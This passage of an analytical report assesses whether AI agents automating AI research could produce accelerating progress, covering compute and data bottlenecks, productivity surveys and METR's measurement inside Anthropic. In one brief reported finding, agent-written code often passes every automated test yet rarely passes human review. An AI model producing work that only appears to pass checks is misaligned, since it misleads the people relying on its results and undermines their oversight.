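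No company publishes the share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but a fraction can only grow that much if it starts at 1% or less. The exchange rate between better models and more copies comes from a 2023 study, so it too may be out of date. Still, a company could easily measure the share, and outsiders would learn more from watching it rise than from another survey of how productive engineers feel.

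### Growth in spurts

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose AI can improve only one of the two necessary processes in the earlier training run, each of which uses half the compute. At first, a 1% gain in that process makes the whole run about 0.5% more efficient. Once AI has cut the compute the process needs by a factor of ten, the process accounts for only one eleventh of what the run still uses, so a further 1% gain improves the whole by 0.09%. That is less than a fifth of the original effect, and a loop that was self-sustaining at the start would probably no longer be. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely because AI's abilities are uneven. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in the software that runs finished models, and least in the design of new networks.

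Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, develop a similar idea. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low ones. If q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a are the amounts of searching by humans and by agents (each adjusted for how fast they find apples), the fraction still on the tree is

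q × e^(−h−a) + (1 − q) × e^(−h).

Suppose there were 100 apples, 60 of them low enough for a robot to reach, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. That leaves 30 low apples and 20 high ones. A robot soon picks the 30 low ones. A second robot of the same height then has nothing to pick, although a second person would have been as useful as the first. People keep picking the 20 high apples, and each month they pick the same percentage of the remaining apples as they did before the robot came.

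In most economic models, better AI permanently raises the pace of research. Here, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, and then the pace returns to its old level until the next generation arrives. In practice the jumps would blur together, because companies release models often and each human discovery opens up new improvements that agents can make.

The evidence from early 2026 fits this fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent for two days to improve a small training program that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11%. Most of these adjusted constants and similar details. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, people have produced some deep ideas. One of them, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21% and has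 since been used to train much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems each cut the time by about 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR experiment on the same problem, which measured how much improvement a given amount of spending produced. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

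All of this comes from a few small optimization problems, and Tom Cunningham led both papers and the METR experiment. In one exception, another AI system wrote a program for graphics chips that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human programmers but better executed.

More importantly, we can infer little about the loop from a plateau in one generation of agents. In the apple-picking model, each apple is an improvement to AI, so picking apples makes the next robot taller. The process sustains itself if each apple picked raises the next robot enough to bring more than one new apple within reach. That depends on how densely the apples hang just above the present robot's reach, which nobody can observe. Tadepalli makes a different objection, that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as unlimited.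 If chips are scarce, a robot may not have time to pick every apple it can reach.

An acceleration might also be confined to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms, which is all the loop needs, from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could become better and better at optimization, programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but improve no faster than before at law or management, because those abilities depend on data that is hard to get.

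The third premise would then be true of algorithmic efficiency, but the effects outside the company would be smaller and very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they add that it might not stay narrow. A system that only optimized benchmarks could come across a method for learning from far less data, which could improve AI at nearly everything.

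### Research judgement

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to choose a good question, guess which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, and abandon an unpromising project early. People may well keep this part of the work, because companies have far fewer examples of it to train AI on than they have for programming. Finding out whether such a choice was right is slow and expensive.

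Experience with agents gives this some support. Karpathy found that they became "cagey" when he gave them open-ended problems. On several optimization benchmarks, agents made superficial improvements and failed to find new algorithms. In one of the largest successes on such a test, an agent made a program 142 times faster by replacing slow general-purpose code with calls to a standard library.

The evidence on the other side is growing but is not strong. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Other researchers have found that experts rate AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones. Neither result shows that AI could direct a research programme. Choosing between options someone has already laid out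 is easier than noticing that there is a choice to make, and an idea that experts rate highly may still fail when someone tries it.

I find it hard to see why AI could never acquire judgement. People acquire it by watching many experiments succeed and fail, and an AI company has records of more experiments than any one person could follow. Agents can also make up for poor judgement by trying more things. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a small example of how quickly people give up a task, in this case reviewing code, when it slows them down. But code review is a much easier case, because automated tests catch many mistakes before anyone has to rely on the reviewer.

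Even a lasting limit would allow a large speed-up. If judgement takes 5% of research time and AI makes everything else almost instant, a company can do up to 20 times as much research with the same staff and a fixed mix of tasks. Progress would speed up by less because of duplicated effort, to about 6 times its earlier rate if λ is 0.6. It would then slow down as ideas got harder to find, because there would be no more work to hand over to AI.

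To rule out a self-sustaining loop in this way, one has to claim that some fixed part of research will stay with people. A part that shrinks slowly may not be enough, because Tadepalli's condition for capability can hold even when people's share falls by only a quarter with each doubling of effort. I don't know of good evidence that any part is fixed. Cunningham and a coauthor similarly say in their note that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

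AI might also become better at judgement than any person. Tadepalli's measure of capability counts only the tasks that people can do, so superhuman judgement would appear in the model as a gain in efficiency. That gain could be large, because a researcher who guesses right twice as often needs about half as many experiments to find each improvement. At a company with a fixed stock of chips, this could matter more than any amount of faster programming.

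## Whether compute, data or time would stop the loop

Better software does not produce more chips, more text to learn from or shorter experiments. This is the main objection to the third premise, and it would apply even if AI could do every task that researchers do now. But software can use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently, so the objection holds only if AI research depends heavily on a resource that better software can't use more efficiently. That resource might be compute for experiments, compute for the final training run, data or time.

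### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. It used documents that OpenAI gave to investors and that journalists later saw. The documents imply that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year. The final training runs for the models it released, such as GPT-4.5, cost only about $500 million. The $5 billion total is rough because it includes projections for the last months of the year and a guess about how OpenAI spread some costs over time.

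Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before selling shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Not all of the rest went to experiments, because companies also use compute to generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the experiments' share of the calculations is lower than their share of spending.

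Companies evidently think testing ideas is worth a great deal of compute. But we can't tell from the figures whether better researchers could manage with less.

### Substitutes or complements

Suppose a company has ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips. If labour and compute are complements, the researchers will have to wait for chips to test most of their new ideas. But labour could substitute for compute if they planned each experiment more carefully, dropped weak ideas before testing them and learned more from small runs.

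The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this for inputs just as it did for tasks in the previous section. If labour and compute start with equal weight, research effort is

(½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The 900-fold case is the increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulations.

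| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast software can progress, but the limit can be high. Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if σ is 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

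Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case, assuming full automation and fixed compute. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that the return to research effort (r) is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to be above 1. With a share of one third, the product is a third of r, which is below 1 for all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. A constant staff of humans could then cause one without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

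To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. They collected data on wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

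When they measured raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the company's largest models the compute could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

An example with invented figures shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative prices has caused a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest models also became 100 times bigger. An experiment near that size needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Companies run the same number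 of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch's breakdown suggests that research used several times as much compute as the final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was. Assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate depends only on how headcounts changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

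The estimate from raw compute rests on better data but is also fragile. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, below the critical value. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

### How big an experiment has to be

More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a company's chips can carry out ten full-sized training runs a year, and its researchers then double algorithmic efficiency. The same chips can now train 20 models a year as good as last year's best. If researchers can still learn what they need from experiments on such models, the supply of experiments has doubled along with the supply of AI researchers. Because both inputs have grown equally, how well one substitutes for the other no longer matters, and the condition for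 an explosion is again that r is above 1.

But the company will also use the better software to train a stronger flagship model with as much compute as before. If a useful experiment has to be close to that model in size, the company can still run only ten a year. Chan and colleagues make this point about Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. They argue that efficiency gains help research and training equally, so they don't remove the bottleneck by themselves.

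The dispute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict large results. Researchers already extrapolate from runs far smaller than the final one, and AI systems might learn to do it better. If a company can trust experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-sized run, it can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-sized run. If AI made experiments at a ten-thousandth reliable, the same chips would support ten times as many. But small runs may reveal less about the final model as that model grows.

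Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which a company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

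A trial would measure σ better with a large change in labour than with a small one. According to the table, doubling the labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that ordinary luck in research could easily hide. With ten times the labour, effort rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. A company can't hire ten times as many people for a trial, but it could run ten times as many agents. The result would apply only to work that agents can do, which is also the work that matters most for the loop.

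### Methods that only help at large scale

AI companies need compute for final training runs as well as for experiments. Some methods save much more compute in a large run than in a small one. If most methods are like this, past progress in algorithms depended on growing stocks of chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers and removed one modern component at a time. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

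They then compared the two types of network at different sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the size of training runs in 2023, they estimated that the switch to an early style of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later change in how developers divided compute between a bigger network and more text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. They could explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it, counted in doublings. Only the 2.6-fold gain mentioned in the previous section did not depend on scale.

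The largest of these figures are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues' biggest Transformer had 29 million weights, and they extended their trend to runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones they used to fit it. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with Transformers. Their study also stops in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning heavily.

Even so, the finding supports the earlier suspicion that estimates of r attribute to researchers some progress that came from chips. If a company trained ever larger Transformers without changing the design, its models would seem to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but would show no gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

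Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show what this could mean for the loop. Let C be the ability of a model, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is fixed at 100. If A is 50, C is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles C to 10,000, but raising it to 200 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If the company then doubles its compute to 200, C jumps to 40,000. Automated researchers might therefore build up a stock of methods that pay off only when new chips arrive.

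Nobody claims that the extreme model is literally true, and there are two good replies to the argument behind it. In one, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A company with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for methods that use it better, as academic laboratories with few chips do to some extent today. This explanation is plausible but untested.

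The other reply is that a fixed stock of chips can still be large. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a laboratory that had owned the chips of 2023 since 2012 could have gained the full 3,360-fold in efficiency from the ideas developed between those years, while one limited to very small runs would have gained perhaps 20-fold. The loop depends on how much new methods help at the size of run a company can already carry out, which is now very large. The finding therefore removes much of the evidence that efficiency would keep rising quickly with fixed chips, but it does not show that efficiency would stop rising.

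It also shows how much progress depended on very few ideas. If the next large gain requires a design as new as the Transformer was, the agents described in the previous section may not produce it, because they mostly find small optimizations. Limited compute would also make such a design harder to recognise, because in a small test it might look like a minor improvement or even a step backwards.

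### Running short of data

Developers have trained language models mainly on text from the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are.

One way around the data shortage is to learn more from each piece of text. If most new methods do this, as some researchers argue, better algorithms reduce the need for data as well as compute. Others think that most of what is counted as progress in algorithms has come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering internet text and creating practice tasks and examples for later stages of training. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, since a company can't remove the same poor material twice. The tasks and examples may be easier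 to expand, and AI could help design them.

Synthetic data with automatic checks is the most promising source of new training data. Models already learn to program by practising on tasks that a computer can mark. This method needs no new human text, and it has also driven much of the recent progress in mathematics. It suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether training became faster. In biology, by contrast, a model may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result that is expensive and hard to interpret.

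A data shortage therefore seems more likely to produce the narrow acceleration described in the previous section than to prevent any acceleration. But it could stop the loop if the automatic checks were too crude to train a better researcher.

### Waiting for a training run

The longest delay in AI research is probably the final training run, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Even a very large team of AI researchers has to wait for the run to finish before it can use the new model.

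More efficient training could shorten training runs, but only to the extent that a company doesn't use the gain to train a better model. After an eightfold improvement, it could cut a 90-day run to about 11 days and get a model no better than the old one, or keep the run at 90 days and get a much better model. It could also halve the length of the run and still have four times the effective compute.

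Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, with further training or better tools. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes GPT-5's smaller final run partly to market pressure, since a bigger one would have taken longer. But OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 in total, including experiments, and its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

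Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far such methods can go. However, a minimum training time would mainly slow the loop rather than stop it. If a company could make only one new model every three months, and each doubled algorithmic efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year, several times faster than the field's recent progress. Once training time reached its minimum, progress would keep accelerating only if each new model brought a larger gain than the last.

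### Buying more compute and data

A company can also pay for what its software can't supply. Better AI earns more revenue, revenue buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, April 2026) provides a general theory of such economic loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a whole economy and to a single AI firm. They say the loop is self-evidently already at work inside firms.

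In this model, growth accelerates if the combined strength of the following loops is above 1:

- better AI improves the algorithms directly;
- extra revenue buys training compute and data, which improve the next model;
- extra revenue buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, which improves the algorithms.

The economic loops can therefore make up for a software loop that is too weak alone. On the rough figures in the previous section, the software loop had a strength of about 0.6, because one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 9%, against a threshold of 15%. The other loops would have to add 0.4. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and we ignore purchases of data, each extra point would have to raise the output of new compute by about 4%. This calculation has all the weaknesses of the 9% estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues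 have not yet estimated the economic loops themselves.

An acceleration of this kind would not satisfy the third premise as this report defines it, because physical compute would be growing, but it could matter just as much to everyone outside the company. Davidson and his coauthors also consider AI that automates research into both hardware and software. They find, according to Chan and colleagues, that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

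AI companies are already putting a lot of money into this loop. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A company's compute can also grow faster than the total supply of chips if it rents from others, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX.

But the loop is slow, because new chips need factories, buildings and electricity that take years to provide. AI companies can raise money faster, but Cunningham and colleagues note that they pay for much of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as what customers pay. If investors became pessimistic, companies might have to buy less compute even while their models were improving.

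The size of the economy also limits how fast compute can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and building compute much faster would require dramatic economic changes. If that spending tripled twice, it would reach $9 trillion a year, close to a third of US output. Few companies could raise that much unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster.

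Local opposition can also hold up data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in a year, so the effect on the total compute supply has probably been small. The effect could grow if the remaining sites with enough electricity are in places where residents object.

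## How much AI-written software has sped up AI research

Companies can measure the speedup by counting the code that AI writes for them, asking their researchers how much more they get done, or tracking how fast their models improve. Code counts are the easiest to obtain and tend to give large numbers, but the threshold argument depends on how fast the models improve. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, puts engineering at 1.6 times its speed without AI, but AI progress as a whole at only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because progress also depends on other work, compute and data.

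### Counting code

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 and more than 90% in September. Engineers there were typing little of the code themselves by then, but that does not mean projects finished sooner, since the work people still do around the code may take as long as before.

The amount of code per person is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company also says it does not reward people for writing more lines.

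Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher accomplishes. He finds that this holds under every standard economic model. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

In a simple model, a researcher's output depends on code, with a weight of 40%, and on everything else. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. But agents often write more code than a job needs. If eight times as much code includes only 2.5 times as much useful code, output rises by a factor of 1.44.

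Demirer and colleagues' study of developers on GitHub shows how large that discount can be. With the latest tools, those developers also produced about eight times as many lines, but they released only 20% to 30% more software. Anthropic's engineers may use agents much better than the average developer does. Even so, Kwa's estimate depends mostly on an assumption about the quality of the lines, and no one outside the company can check that assumption.

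### What researchers say they gain

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. METR also gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

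The slowdown no longer reflects current tools, which have improved so much since then. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it did not get a reliable answer. Some developers refused to work without AI, as an earlier section described. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and that it could not time a task properly when a developer ran several agents at once. The first trial is still useful because it found that skilled people were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

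This is a reason to doubt the much larger gains that staff at AI companies report. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines the later claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI and technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The essay describes this equivalence as very unlikely.

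By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people answered them with little effort and a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

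Even a true twelvefold gain would multiply research output by only 2.3, the cube root of 12, in the hypothetical firm of an earlier section, where staff account for a third of research and compute for most of the rest. If the staff overestimated threefold, the real gain was fourfold and output would still rise by a factor of 1.6. A large error in the survey therefore leads to a smaller error in the estimate of research speed, provided that staff and chips can replace each other as easily as the cube-root formula assumes.

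For *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up to its September report, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. This is a better question because it requires them to state a specific trade-off. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

We can use the same formula to convert both answers into research output. A team that loses 30% of its compute keeps 0.7^(2/3), or 79%, of its output, so agents worth that loss must raise output by about 27%. A team that loses 40% of its people keeps 84%, which implies a gain of about 19%. The two estimates are fairly close, and both are far below a doubling. However, the question was hypothetical, and the formula's weights come from an invented firm. If some researchers assumed they could fall back on older agents, the figures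 also leave out part of what AI contributes.

OpenAI's staff behave as if the agents are worth a lot. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from roughly $600 in late August, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At $2,400 a day, a working year of agents would cost $600,000, more than the hypothetical firm paid each researcher. But the company pays less than list price for its own models, and a researcher who does not pay the bill has little reason to stop adding agents when another is no longer worth its cost.

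### How much agents do alone

Agents could also speed up research by doing whole pieces of it, and both companies have tried to measure this. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight.

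According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area. Companies have no standard method for rating AI's share of the work, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

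The two published percentages are consistent with very different futures. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. If the share rises in a straight line, it reaches 100% in early 2028, but if it follows an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does, it passes 90% in February 2027. The share might also level off well before either date if the remaining work is of a kind that Claude cannot lead.

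OpenAI's figures are more detailed because the company estimates how often agents succeed at tasks of a given length. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

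AI succeeds less often on real work than you would expect from coding tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although no outsider has audited the figure. Anthropic's training-code and research-decision tests, described earlier, leave out part of real work because someone had already set the problem.

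In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam bases a broader criticism on this gap. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, so forecasts built on METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in a real company. He points out that the length of task agents could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted. The forecasts he criticises include AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI companies automate their own research.

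He is right about the level. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, succeeds about half the time on METR's tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours in October.

The evidence on growth is more mixed. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at that modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, implies a threefold rise over the same period, so OpenAI's data do not clearly contradict it. Progress toward high reliability seems to have been slower, which matters for agents that work unattended but much less for an assistant whose failures a researcher can notice and discard.

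Naam also says he uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has published less detail than OpenAI. The largest measured speed-up comes from Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models improve avoids many of these problems, because the result includes any delays that cancel out gains in coding. METR took this measurement inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

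Anthropic gave METR access that few outsiders have had. It shared the scores of unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, according to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

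METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

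The confidence interval is based on only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, though 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, says that almost every version gave around two. The published score data don't resolve three main doubts.

A single large jump may look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two*, written when Mythos Preview appeared, gives the size of the gain. Toby Ord allows for such a jump and finds that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

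Three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's data, whose training ended between July and October, help to test this reading. A similar estimate in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, made without these models, was 1.7. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, which would be surprising if progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos.

The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line, and found a good fit with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. That seems the most natural reading of the public data, but it depends on a few points. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

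Anthropic's improvement may also look unusually fast because the company started behind its competitors on these tests and then caught up. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. However, METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of the loop appeared earlier, checked the result against public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on the result, but the check convinced him.

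Finally, the index covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and agents may have improved much less at open-ended work, as OpenAI's internal figures suggest. But the index could also miss progress. METR notes that scores in mathematics have not risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### What METR attributes to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

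If that guess is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Dividing the headline figure of 1.9 by 1.2 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.6, still well above the earlier estimate of 1.15 or 1.2. This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong.

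METR's published case for the 80% is partly that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Staff also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas, and one said they found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that either could have kept it going for a year.

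The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence for METR's account than it seems. A coding tool released in October helps to make models that finish training months later, so it can't explain much of an improvement that begins in the same month. METR's account can therefore be right only if other causes started the acceleration and AI then took over from them, which may well have happened.

METR confidently rules out training compute as a contributor, but compute for experiments may also have contributed. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. More experiments would speed up research even without help from agents, but they would explain an acceleration only if their number grew faster than in earlier years.

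METR's sources inside Anthropic said that progress came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from research that AI did entirely on its own. This fits Anthropic's index, in which AI takes part in nearly all the work but leads only a quarter of it. The measured speed-up therefore came before full automation, so the models of a fully automated company do not yet describe Anthropic. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

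METR also looked for the bottlenecks discussed in the previous section and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. In an opening note to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

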